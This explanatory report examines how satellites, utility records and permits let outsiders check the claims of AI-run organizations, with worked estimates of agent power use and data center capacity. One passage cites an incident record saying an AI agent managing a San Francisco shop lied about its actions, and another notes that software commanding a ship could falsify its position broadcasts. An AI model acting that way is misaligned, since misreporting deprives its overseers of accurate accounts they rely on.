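# Physical traces of AI-run organizations: what satellites and other outside observers can see

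## AI-run organizations and the instruments that can observe them

An AI-run organization is a firm or agency in which AI systems make and carry out most operating decisions, regardless of which humans formally own or head it. Such an organization could do most of its work in software, such as trading, writing code, answering customers and paying suppliers, without any staff coming to a workplace. The software still needs computers, which draw electricity, give off heat and occupy a building. If the organization also handles goods, trucks and ships have to move them. These are all physical traces, meaning changes in the material world that an activity causes and that outsiders can measure. Some traces can be measured by remote sensing, which is measurement from a distance by satellite, aircraft or drone. Others appear in radio signals or in the records of utilities and suppliers. The practical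 question is how far outsiders can use these traces to check what the organization reports about itself.

### What counts as AI-run

The definition depends on who makes the decisions, so automation alone does not satisfy it. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) sets a similar condition for groups of AI agents, which are AI systems that choose and take actions with little supervision. The agents may receive outside input, but they must remain the main decision-makers. Trading algorithms on financial exchanges do not meet that condition because they execute strategies that people at the trading firms wrote in advance, so even a bank with ten thousand such programs is run by people.

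*AI is the Strategy* (2025) draws the same distinction for companies. A manufacturer with assembly lines and automatic bookkeeping still counts as human-run as long as people make the large decisions about how the business provides value. A middle grade falls between that firm and a fully autonomous one, in which AI proposes and acts while people set the objectives and step in selectively. Whether such a firm counts as AI-run depends on how often people overrule the software, which an outsider will rarely know.

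No established firm appears to meet the definition. BCG, a consultancy, has described an "AI-only firm" with an AI chief executive and no human employees, but calls the topic nascent and conceptual. As of July 2026, the startup Skyfall AI was still planning to buy a company and give an AI real authority over it, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026). The closest working case is a small shop in San Francisco where an AI agent orders stock, sets prices and schedules the staff. The startup behind it has had to intervene several times, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). No well-documented example from a public agency comes as close.

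Most of the evidence about physical traces comes from organizations that people run. It also applies to AI-run organizations, because a server or a truck leaves the same trace whoever gives the orders. For the same reason, a trace does not reveal whether a person or a machine made the decision behind it. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) remarks that the San Francisco shop Luna manages could pass for any other in its neighborhood. An outsider with a camera can test many claims about an AI-run organization, but can hardly test the claim that AI runs it.

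### Why look from outside

Auditors have long ranked evidence by where it comes from. PCAOB oversees auditors of public companies in the United States, and its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, rates evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company as more reliable than evidence from internal sources alone. It also rates evidence the auditor obtains directly above second-hand evidence, and it states that questioning the company's personnel is not sufficient by itself.

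The case for this ranking gets stronger when software runs the company. In an ordinary firm, different people keep the ledger, count the stock and watch the cameras, so a false entry in one place tends to clash with a true one in another unless several people collude. In the San Francisco shop, as etailment describes it, a single agent handles banking, email, bookkeeping, surveillance cameras, purchasing and staff schedules. If one system writes all the records, their agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate. Even without any intent to deceive, a model that mistakenly records a delivery as received could repeat the error in every file it keeps. *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, reports that the same agent lied about its actions in the store, but the monitor labels that summary as AI-generated,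 so it deserves little weight.

Nuclear safeguards are the most developed model for checking declarations against outside evidence. *Information collection and evaluation*, from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), explains that states supply the great majority of the information the agency uses. The agency compares their declarations with its own inspections, open sources and a small amount of material from third parties, then takes up any inconsistency with the state. It routinely uses commercial satellite images to evaluate what states report and to plan visits. Karen Steinmaus, an IAEA official, has said that the images are especially important for places the agency cannot access.

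AI governance researchers have borrowed the idea. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) define a verification mechanism as a process or tool that makes one party more confident that another is following agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. They write about treaties between states, but note that many of the mechanisms would also help a government regulate domestic companies.

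Outside observation also has weaknesses, which auditors recognize. PCAOB cautions that watching a process gives evidence only about the moment of watching, and that people may behave differently when watched. Both points apply to satellites. Their orbits are mostly public, so an organization that knows when a satellite will pass can keep its yard empty until the satellite has gone. PCAOB's standard also distinguishes existence from completeness. A photograph can confirm that a warehouse in the accounts exists, but not that the accounts list every warehouse.

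### Four questions to ask of any activity

Whether a physical trace helps an outsider depends on four things, which later sections apply to each kind of evidence:

1. Does the activity change anything physical?
2. Can an outsider detect the change, that is, establish that a trace exists?
3. Can the outsider attribute it, that is, establish which organization caused it?
4. Does the trace show what the organization did, or only how much?

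Larkfield is an invented firm run by AI agents. It trades shares, writes accounting software for other companies, and ships bicycle parts from a warehouse it rents.

When Larkfield buys shares, a server sends a message of perhaps a few hundred bytes. Transistors switch and a little electricity turns into heat, but no instrument outside the building could pick out that one event. Even if one could, it would not reveal the size of the order, because an order for ten dollars leaves the same trace as an order for ten million. The broker and the exchange hold documents that name the account and may be enough to establish what happened, but an outside observer can read them only if somebody grants access.

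The software work is heavier. Larkfield's coding agents run day and night on servers that it rents in a large data center shared with other tenants. Suppose the agents draw 250 kilowatts and the whole building draws 50 megawatts. An outsider can easily detect the building and can often find out who operates it. But Larkfield's share is half of one percent, and a warm afternoon may change the building's consumption by more than that. The outsider therefore can't separate Larkfield's use from the other tenants' unless the operator opens its customer records.

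If Larkfield moved to its own building, the building's electricity use and heat would be easy to attribute to it. They would show roughly how hard the servers were working, but not whether they were writing accounting software or planning trades. Scher and Thiergart judge that classifying what chips do from measures such as power consumption is likely difficult when a well-resourced state is trying to hide the activity. They leave open that it could work, especially if inspectors get temporary access to the code, but outside observers would not have that access.

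The warehouse is the easiest to observe. Good photographs show trucks arriving, pallets in the yard and lights on at night. A lease, a sign or a delivery address ties the site to Larkfield, provided that no other tenant uses the same loading docks. Counting trucks over several months gives an idea of volume. Observers can't see what is in the boxes, but the type of vehicle can narrow the possibilities. A refrigerated trailer, for example, is probably carrying goods that need to stay cold.

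How visible an activity is has little to do with how much it matters. If Larkfield reported that it had closed the warehouse while trucks kept arriving every morning, an outsider could catch the contradiction by buying a few images. Images would not reveal misreported trading, even if trading brought in nearly all of Larkfield's money.

### Electricity, heat and the PUE ratio

Computing is easier to observe than its products suggest, because nearly all the electricity it uses becomes heat. A processor works by switching transistors, and each switch charges or discharges a tiny capacitance. Charging a capacitance C to a voltage V draws CV² of energy from the supply. Half of that energy becomes heat in the circuit during charging, and the other half becomes heat during discharging. The energy in current that leaks through idle transistors and in air moved by the fans also becomes heat.

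A data center produces information, which carries almost no energy out of the building. An optical transmitter sends roughly a milliwatt of light down its fiber, so ten thousand of them would export about ten watts from a site that consumes ten million. A steel mill or a battery factory, by contrast, ships out part of the energy it uses in its product. A data center also cannot store much heat, because the servers would overheat and shut down, so its cooling system has to remove heat about as fast as electricity arrives.

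An outsider can look for this heat, with some complications. If a site cools its servers by evaporating water, much of the heat leaves in the vapor and does little to warm the roof. A site that burns gas to generate its own electricity gives off waste heat from its generators as well as its servers.

The heat also comes from more than the servers. IT power is the electricity that servers, storage and network equipment use. Facility power is IT power plus cooling, conversion losses and lighting. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, links the two:

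PUE = facility power ÷ IT power

A PUE of 1 would mean that every watt reached the computing equipment. The current edition of the international standard for PUE (ISO/IEC, 2026) bases the ratio on energy consumed over a period, but the same ratio of power is good enough for an estimate at a given moment.

Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) reports that a 2026 industry survey found an average PUE (the ratio of facility power to IT power) of 1.52, while new and very large sites routinely report 1.3 or lower. Suppose an outside observer measures a site's facility power at 15.2 megawatts. The computing equipment uses 10 megawatts if the PUE is 1.52, but about 11.7 if it is 1.3. The assumed PUE therefore changes the observer's estimate of computing power by 17 percent, before any measurement error. PUE figures also come from operators, so the estimate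 still depends on self-reported data. Fans inside a server count as IT power, so an operator who replaces them with pumps outside the racks can raise the PUE even if total consumption falls.

### The instruments

A satellite sensor's usefulness depends largely on its ground resolution (the width on the ground of one image pixel) and its revisit time (the interval between two images of the same place). Satellites that provide free, regular images of wide areas usually have coarse resolution. Finer images usually come from commercial satellites, and a customer has to request them for a chosen site. The figures below are typical values.

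| Instrument | Records | Ground resolution | Revisit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical, free | Reflected sunlight | 10 m | About 5 days |
| Optical, commercial | Reflected sunlight | 0.3 to 3 m | Daily, sometimes several times a day on order |
| Thermal infrared | Heat radiation from surfaces | 100 m free; 3.5 m at best commercially | About 8 days free; commercial images on order |
| Synthetic aperture radar | Echoes of the satellite's own radio pulses | About 20 m free; 0.25 to 1 m commercial | 6 to 12 days free; daily or better on order |
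| Night-light | Artificial light after dark | About 750 m | Nightly |
| Atmospheric gas | Sunlight that gases absorb | Several km for nitrogen dioxide; 25 to 30 m for methane plumes | Daily for nitrogen dioxide; plume images on order |
| AIS | Ships' own radio broadcasts | No image; position to about 10 m | Seconds to minutes, within range of a receiver |

Optical sensors produce images that look like ordinary photographs taken from above. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* counts anything finer than one meter as high resolution and gives prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At half-meter resolution, an articulated truck about 16 meters long and 2.5 meters wide covers about 32 by 5 pixels. In the free 10-meter images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, the same truck is less than two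 pixels long, so those images are better suited to observing buildings and earthworks. Clouds and roofs block the view.

Thermal infrared sensors measure the radiation that warm surfaces emit, by day or night, but not through cloud. Analysts use these measurements to infer the temperature of roofs, soil and pavement, known as land surface temperature, which can differ widely from air temperature. The free images from the American Landsat satellites are so coarse that they blend a whole roof with the parking lot beside it. HotSat-2, which the company SatVu launched in March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 meters, which the Federation of American Scientists believes would likely reveal useful features of buildings.

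Synthetic aperture radar sends out its own radio pulses and builds an image from the echoes. It combines many echoes collected along the satellite's path, which produces a sharper image than its antenna could otherwise achieve. It works at night and through cloud, so it is the natural backup when optical images fail. Metal objects such as vehicles and ships return strong echoes, but the images have no color and take training to read.

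Night-light sensors record lamps, flares and fires after dark. One pixel covers a whole industrial estate, so the data can show a district growing brighter over months but can rarely isolate one warehouse. The sensors could also miss activity at sites where machines work without people, since those machines may need very little lighting.

Gas sensors identify gases by the wavelengths they absorb from sunlight passing through the atmosphere. Nitrogen dioxide is useful for detecting engines and gas turbines because combustion produces it and it lasts only hours in daylight, so a high reading points to a nearby source upwind. Each pixel is several kilometers across, so emissions from a city or a busy road can easily mask those from a single site. Finer instruments can map individual methane plumes, but these usually come from leaks, so they are better evidence of a site's fuel supply than of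 its exhaust.

The Automatic Identification System (AIS) is a radio system that ships use to broadcast their identity and position, and international rules require it on most larger vessels. A ship under way transmits every few seconds, and coastal stations or satellites pick up the signal. Attribution takes almost no work because the message includes the ship's identity, although finding out whose cargo is on board takes other records. The ship supplies this information itself, so a crew can switch the transmitter off or feed it a false position, and so could software in command of the vessel. An outsider who doubts an AIS track needs one of the other instruments, usually radar, to check whether a ship is really there.

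## Calculating how much power and space the computing needs

Whether an outsider can pick out an organization's computing with these instruments depends largely on how many AI agents it runs at the same time. A rough estimate of the power takes one line of arithmetic:

facility power = (agents running at once ÷ agents served per chip) × facility power per chip

In this section, a chip is an AI accelerator such as the Nvidia H100, a 2022 processor that researchers still use for comparison. One chip can work on requests from several agents at once. Large models run across several chips, so the number of agents per chip is an average. For example, a group of eight chips serving 80 agents averages ten agents per chip.

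### From agents to megawatts

Facility power per chip is fairly well known. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts alone and roughly 150 megawatts with their servers and network. That is 0.7 kilowatts for each chip alone and 1.5 kilowatts per chip in total. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, similarly says the chips use less than half of an AI data center's power.

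The true figure could be anywhere from about 1 to 2 kilowatts. The overheads that Teague and colleagues list leave out cooling. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, gives facility power as about 1.3 times IT power, which would raise the estimate from 1.5 kilowatts to nearly 2. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts accelerators' share of a data center's power at 50 to 70 percent, which would instead lower the 1.5 kilowatts to between 1 and 1.4.

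The number of agents per chip is much harder to estimate. Ten is an assumption, and the table shows how the results change if the true number is 1 or 100.

| Agents running at once | 1 agent per chip | 10 agents per chip | 100 agents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 kW | 15 kW | 1.5 kW |
| 30,000 | 45 MW | 4.5 MW | 450 kW |
| 1,000,000 | 1,500 MW | 150 MW | 15 MW |

A million agents could therefore need more power than a large nuclear reactor produces, or no more than a mid-sized factory uses. If ten agents share a chip, each accounts for 150 watts. At that rate, the 250 kilowatts that the fictional firm Larkfield used in its shared data center would support about 1,700 agents on about 170 chips.

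### How many agents a chip can serve

The number of requests a chip can handle at once depends largely on its memory. While a model works on a request, it stores intermediate results, known as the KV cache, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text so far. Longer texts need a larger cache, which leaves room for fewer requests.

Chung and colleagues measured the effect with Qwen 3 32B, a mid-sized open model, on a single B200, a newer Nvidia chip with more memory than the H100. The chip could handle 512 ordinary conversations at once. The maximum fell to 128 when the model solved problems that needed long chains of reasoning, with answers averaging about 7,000 tokens. Across their tests, handling more requests together could cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five, so operators have good reason to run as many requests at once as their chips can handle.

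Agent requests contain far more text than either of those workloads. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) cites production data from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in which the median agent request had 68,000 tokens of context and the median chat request had around 1,000 or fewer. A 68,000-token request would take up nearly ten times the memory of a 7,000-token answer, so if memory were the only limit, the B200 that held 128 reasoning requests would hold about 13 agent requests. It would hold fewer with a larger model and more if the agents shared part of their context.

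Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, measured the power drawn by a whole server, not just its chips. One agent, built on a 27-billion-parameter model, worked through 50 coding tasks with sole use of a server containing two recent Nvidia chips. The server drew 1,406 watts on average, and each task used about 0.83 kilowatt-hours. The chips' combined draw fell from about 800 watts to 150 whenever the agent stopped to run a test or search a file. Another agent could have used the chips during those pauses.

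The same server then answered chat requests, up to about 20 at a time, and drew 1,375 watts. That is ten requests for each of its two chips, which matches the assumption above, although chat requests need less computing than an agent's. The server used about as much power for one agent as for 20 conversations, so even a perfect reading of its electricity meter would not have shown how many agents were running. Luo and colleagues tested only one server and one model, so the numbers may not apply to larger installations.

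### Checking the estimate against energy per task

Another way to estimate the power per agent is to use published energy figures, which are most consistent for chatbots. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of 134 published estimates, gives 0.34 watt-hours for a short chat answer, with a range of 0.16 to 0.99. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* gives a median of 0.31 watt-hours for large, well-run deployments. Much of the remaining spread comes from differences in what each estimate includes. Google reported 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant, but 0.10 when counting only the active chips.

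An agent's energy use is harder to estimate because one instruction can set off dozens of model calls, each of which processes the accumulated context again. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, derived the energy per token from Epoch AI's estimate for a chat query and applied it to his own logs from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. His median session used about 41 watt-hours over 24 model calls, or about 1.7 watt-hours per call.

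Zeke Hausfather made a similar estimate in *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, 2026). Over eight weeks he typed 1,138 prompts into Claude Code, which led to just over 14,000 model calls. These used an estimated 170 kilowatt-hours, with a range of 70 to 330, or about 150 watt-hours per prompt and 12 per call. Each of his calls used seven times as much energy as Couch's, probably mainly because they were longer, averaging about 230,000 tokens against Couch's 25,000. About 96 percent of Hausfather's tokens were context the model had already processed and was rereading from its cache. No provider discloses how much energy this rereading takes, so Hausfather tried values from 1 to 25 percent of the energy for fresh text.

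The Copilot request falls between these two users. By Couch's factors, as Bahi records them, a million tokens use 1,950 watt-hours as output, 390 as fresh input and 39 as cached input. The median Copilot request had 247 output tokens, about 5,000 fresh ones and 63,000 cached ones:

(247 × 1,950 + 5,000 × 390 + 63,000 × 39) ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 4.9 watt-hours

Cached text accounts for half of the result, even at a tenth of the energy per token.

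Turning energy per call into power requires knowing how often an agent makes a call, and Anthropic has published figures that allow a guess. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reported for Reuters in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. They made more than a billion decisions that month. Thirty thousand agents running for 744 hours comes to 22 million agent-hours, so each agent made about 45 decisions an hour, or one every 80 seconds. If every decision took one model call, the different energy figures give these results:

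| Basis for energy per call | Wh per call | Watts per agent | Power for 30,000 agents | Implied agents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer (Bahi) | 0.34 | 15 | 0.5 MW | about 100 |
| Median session (Couch) | 1.7 | 77 | 2.3 MW | 20 |
| Median Copilot request, Couch's factors | 4.9 | 220 | 6.6 MW | 7 |
| Eight weeks of logs (The Climate Brink) | 12 | 540 | 16 MW | 3 |
| The same logs, upper bound | 24 | 1,060 | 32 MW | 1.4 |

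The formula gives 4.5 megawatts, which falls in the middle of the table. The first row is almost certainly too low, because it treats each step of an agent's work as a short chat answer. For agents that carry long contexts, 3 to 20 per chip looks more likely than 100.

These results are rough. A decision may take several calls, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the 30,000 as the number on Anthropic's "most-used" internal platform, so some of the billion decisions may have come from elsewhere. The energy figures are also not independent, because Hausfather used Couch's factors as one of his three methods, and Bahi's 150 watt-hours for a task delegated to an agent comes from Hausfather's logs. Bahi calls the agent figures the least certain in the database and notes that no provider has published measurements for agent systems.

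Luo and colleagues measured an agent directly, but their figure of 0.83 kilowatt-hours per task is over five times Bahi's, even though their model was fairly small. Much of the gap is probably because one agent occupied a whole server. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* finds that prominent estimates based on unrealistic operating conditions overstate energy use by a factor of 4 to 20. But those conditions may be realistic for a small organization that keeps a server in its own office.

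A forum post, *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, estimates power from the amount of work done, assuming about 10 million tokens for the equivalent of one person's eight-hour workday. At the average energy per token in Couch's median session, that is about 690 watt-hours, or 87 watts spread over eight hours. The post originally assumed 140 million tokens, or 1.2 kilowatts, but its author cut the number after seeing data from real agents. An agent may finish a day's work in much less than eight hours, and would then draw proportionally more power while it ran.

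Anthropic is not an AI-run organization, since people still direct its research. Soni reports that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work the company measured. Anthropic's example still shows how many agents an organization can already keep busy.

### Floor area and household equivalents

Teague and colleagues give two examples for estimating floor area, both data centers built for use at sea. A Chinese facility off Shanghai runs 192 racks on 2.3 megawatts, or 12 kilowatts per rack. Microsoft's experimental Natick capsule fitted 240 kilowatts into a steel cylinder 12.2 meters long and 2.8 meters wide, about 7 kilowatts per square meter, but it didn't need space for people to walk around inside. On land, a rack and its share of the aisles might take up 3 square meters. Ostrovsky puts average household consumption in the United States at about 29 kilowatt-hours a day, a steady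 draw of 1.2 kilowatts.

| Agents, at 10 per chip | Facility power | Racks at 12 kW | Floor area for racks | US households |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 kW | 2 | 6 m² | 12 |
| 30,000 | 4.5 MW | 375 | 1,100 m² | 3,700 |
| 1,000,000 | 150 MW | 12,500 | 38,000 m² | 124,000 |

The computers for a hundred agents would fit in a storage room. Thirty thousand agents would need roughly the floor area of a supermarket, and a million would need about five soccer fields. The computer rooms could be several times smaller than this, because a single server with eight H100s accounts for 12 kilowatts and operators often put several in a rack. Cooling equipment, transformers and generators need more space, much of it outdoors, where satellites can see them.

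As a rule of thumb, public analysis of satellite images works well for sites above roughly 50 to 100 megawatts. A site would need 330,000 to 670,000 agents to reach that size at ten agents per chip, or 33,000 to 67,000 at one per chip. Anthropic's 30,000 agents would fall short of 50 megawatts on either assumption. At ten per chip, they would use 4.5 megawatts, less than half a percent of the power of a one-gigawatt site. Epoch AI expected five American data centers to reach about one gigawatt in 2026. Such sites are easy to find, but they are that large mostly because they train models and serve very large numbers of users.

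An organization could also divide its agents among several buildings. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so it helps to put them close together. Agents working on separate tasks don't need that constant exchange. A million of them spread over ten sites would draw 15 megawatts per site, well below the range where image analysis is reliable.

### Capacity as an upper limit

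An observer can estimate a building's power capacity, for instance from the size of its cooling equipment. Dividing that capacity by the facility power per chip gives the largest number of chips the building can run, and so the most computing it can do. Actual use will usually be lower, because operators build for the busiest hour, keep machines in reserve, and may leave part of a new building empty while they wait for chips. The chips that are running could also be training a model or answering customers' questions instead of running the organization's own agents.

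Capacity can therefore show that a reported figure is too high, but not that it is too low. Suppose Larkfield owns a 20-megawatt building and reports only 500 agents. Even if each agent had its own chip, they would need just 0.75 megawatts. An observer could reasonably ask about the other 19 or so megawatts, but Larkfield could truthfully answer that it rents most of the chips to other firms or has not switched them on.

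An exaggerated figure is easier to expose. Suppose instead that Larkfield tells investors it runs a million agents at once, all in its own building, and observers estimate that the building can draw at most 3 megawatts. At ten agents per chip, a million agents would need 150 megawatts, fifty times the estimate. That comparison alone does not disprove the claim. Larkfield might use small models and run many more agents on each chip, so a fair test should use assumptions that favor the firm.

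Three megawatts can run 2,000 H100s, so each would have to serve 500 agents, five times the top of the range used above. If the building had twice the power the observers estimated, each H100 would still have to serve 250. Chung and colleagues found that the newer B200 typically used 35 percent less energy than the H100 at the same limit on response time, so the same power could serve about 50 percent more agents. With both corrections, the load would be equivalent to about 160 agents per H100, which is still above the top of the range.

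Larkfield may well have a million agents on file, but the energy figures also imply that very few could be working at any given moment. Three megawatts divided among a million agents is 3 watts each. At 4.9 watt-hours per call, an agent could make one call about every hour and a half, compared with one decision every 80 seconds at Anthropic.

This check works only if Larkfield claims that all its agents run in that building. If it had said only that it runs a million agents, it could reply that nearly all of them use rented servers elsewhere, and observations of its building could not contradict that. The missing 147 megawatts would be about 15 percent of a one-gigawatt data center's power, and an outsider could not separate Larkfield's use from that of other tenants. Epoch AI lists one of the largest American sites, in New Carlisle, under both Anthropic and Amazon, so even there an outsider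 cannot tell from the site's name whose work the chips are doing.

The upper limit applies to a single site, and it covers the whole organization only if observers know every site the organization uses. Regulators or investors using this check should ask the organization for the address of each site and the megawatts it owns or rents there. Observers can then check the figures for owned sites against photographs, but they will need the landlord's records to confirm the rented share.

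## Satellite photographs and permits of data centers

Outsiders can estimate a building's power capacity from photographs of its cooling equipment, most of which stands outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group counts and measures this equipment and uses the results to estimate how much power the servers can use. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, has a similar model, but the Federation of American Scientists notes that the firm sells it to companies and does not publish it.

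Epoch AI covers 96 data centers with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts, which it estimates is a little under half of the world's AI computing. Nearly all are far larger than anything a small AI-run firm would own, so the method's track record comes from large sites.

### Finding and recognizing a site

Analysts usually first learn of a data center from a company announcement, news story or social media post, then search satellite images of the area for the exact site. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI searched the county and found a large patch of freshly cleared land. The buildings on it matched an Amazon site the group had already identified in Indiana. Such searches also turn up other companies' data centers. While looking for a Meta data center in New Albany, Ohio, the analysts found sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

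Operators reuse their designs, which makes data centers easier to recognize from above. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, a 2026 paper, uses these similarities to confirm from aerial images that an address belongs to a very large data center, then estimates the building's power from its floor area. According to the paper, the images can be out of date, which matters when companies build this fast.

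Epoch AI looks for three features that together set an AI data center apart from a factory or a warehouse. The table combines Epoch AI's descriptions with those of the Federation of American Scientists.

| Feature | Appearance from above | What can mislead an observer |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling equipment | Rectangular units with fans on top, around the building or on its roof | Some chillers stand indoors, and some buildings have no obvious fans |
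| Backup generators | Rows of narrow boxes beside the building, without fans but sometimes with exhaust stacks | They may cover only part of the site's load |
| Substation | A gray slab with transformers, steel frames and cables | It may serve a neighbor, and in China or the Gulf it may be indoors |

A large building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse. Most of these features are recognizable in images with 50-centimeter resolution, but counting the fans on each cooling unit requires 30 centimeters or finer.

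Local permits provide some details that satellite images don't show. Diesel generators pollute the air, so an American data center with backup generators normally needs an air quality permit. The permit documents usually list the generators and their capacity, and may include blueprints and the number of buildings planned. Operators often install enough backup power to run the whole site at its peak, in which case the generators' combined capacity gives a second estimate of the facility's power. But Epoch AI cautions that the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less backup than that, and that many permits never appear online.

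### From fans to megawatts

After finding the cooling equipment, the analyst has to identify its type. Air-cooled chillers are refrigeration machines with many small fans that blow outside air over coils. Each chiller at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 24 fans. Cooling towers evaporate water to remove heat and have a few fans, each several meters across.

Epoch AI collected manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's capacity can be estimated closely from its floor space and the number and diameter of its fans. It uses separate statistical models for chillers and cooling towers. The measurements have to be precise. If a tower's capacity rises in proportion to the area its fans sweep, misjudging the diameter of a 5.5-meter fan by a single 30-centimeter pixel changes the estimate by about 11 percent.

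Three formulas then lead from the cooling equipment to the site's power:

cooling capacity = capacity per unit × number of units

IT power = cooling capacity ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The calculation includes a cooling overhead because the equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting, so its capacity must exceed the IT power. Peak PUE is the site's maximum facility power divided by its maximum IT power. It is usually a little higher than the annual average because cooling systems work hardest on the hottest days. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else.

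Suppose Larkfield owns a building with 12 chillers that can each remove 1.5 megawatts of heat, for a total cooling capacity of 18 megawatts. Dividing by a cooling overhead of 1.2 gives an IT power of 15 megawatts, and multiplying that by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives a facility power of 21 megawatts.

If the analyst already knows how many chips the building contains, a different calculation is possible:

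IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The factor of 1.14 covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch AI trusts this calculation more than the one based on cooling, but companies rarely disclose the number of chips, so Epoch AI mostly uses it as a check. For Abilene, it had six estimates of facility power per building, based on different kinds of evidence, including reported power, cooling equipment and chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

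### Checking the Omaha estimate against its permit

Epoch AI illustrates the cooling model with a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska. A photograph of one building shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's model uses these measurements to calculate a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. Epoch AI compares this figure with a permit document that gives a capacity of 144,480 gallons of water per minute.

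Turning a flow of water into a flow of heat requires an assumption about how much the water cools in the tower. By industry convention, three gallons per minute equal one cooling tower ton, which is 15,000 British thermal units per hour, or 4,396 watts. This corresponds to a temperature drop of about 10 degrees Fahrenheit (5.6 degrees Celsius). The conversion is:

144,480 gallons per minute ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons

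48,160 tons × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 megawatts

The result is within one percent of the model's, but the permit figure covers twice as many towers as the photograph. The Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025) lists 14 towers in two buildings. Each tower has two cells, and each cell circulates up to 5,160 gallons per minute, for a total of 144,480 across all 28 cells. The seven towers in one building therefore circulate only up to 72,240 gallons per minute, which corresponds to about 106 megawatts.

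Either the model overestimated the cooling capacity of these towers by a factor of two, or 210.5 megawatts is the total for both buildings and the caption attributes it to one. A mistake in the caption seems more likely, because Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the group's record for the site, lists 79 megawatts of IT power per building. That is consistent with 105 megawatts of cooling per building but hard to reconcile with 210. The ratio of 105 to 79 is still higher than a peak PUE of 1.2 would suggest, but one spare tower in each building would be enough to explain the difference.

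The generators support the same reading. The fact sheet lists 82 emergency generators, which at full load would burn fuel at a combined rate of about 590 megawatts. If they turn 40 percent of that energy into electricity, they can supply roughly 235 megawatts. Two buildings with 79 megawatts of IT power each would need about 190 megawatts at a peak PUE of 1.2, which leaves a reasonable reserve. If each building had 210 megawatts of cooling, the generators could cover little more than half the load.

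So the permit probably supports the model, at about 105 megawatts per building. Outsiders can learn this much from a permit alone, if they can find it. The department's *Public Notice* gives the street address but names the applicant as Westwood Solutions LLC, so a search for Google's name could easily miss it.

### How wrong the estimates can be

The same cooling unit can remove more or less heat depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI says that, based on the specifications, true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, but it has not seen errors that large in practice. When it had another figure for comparison, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's predictions were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure.

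That range probably overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data. The group's further analysis is a better guide to a new site. It suggests that 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Larkfield's building, estimated at 15 megawatts of IT power, the range is about 11 to 21 megawatts, with a one-in-five chance that the true value lies outside it. An observer could confidently challenge a claim of 75 megawatts, but not a claim of 20.

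These figures assume that the analyst has identified the cooling equipment correctly. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and the model gave 1.5 gigawatts. The analysts saw that this was too high for a building of that size. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts the first building's IT power at 369 megawatts, about a quarter as much. An error of 50 percent might not have been obvious from the building's size.

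Forecasts for Fairwater have also changed considerably. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected that four buildings would draw 3.3 gigawatts by late 2027, though it called its Fairwater figures more speculative than its others. By July 2026, Epoch AI expected eleven buildings with about 2.3 gigawatts of IT power by May 2028. The forecast changed partly because Microsoft changed its plans, as the images show that it has regraded the land for a different layout.

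The model does not work for some buildings. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, though each can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. The gap is serious because the largest site in Epoch AI's collection by IT power is of this kind. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* gives the Indiana site 1,037 megawatts of IT power but lists its cooling as "Unknown". The analysts date the buildings from their roofs and generators, and rely on permits, chip efficiency and outside reporting for the rest. In October 2025, for example, the head of Amazon's cloud business said about 500,000 chips were running there, which was consistent with Epoch AI's judgment that seven buildings were operational.

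An estimate for such a site depends heavily on what the company has told regulators and journalists, so it is a weaker check on the company's claims. A firm that wanted to hide its capacity could choose the same design. Epoch AI expects this to get harder as newer chips pack more power into the same space.

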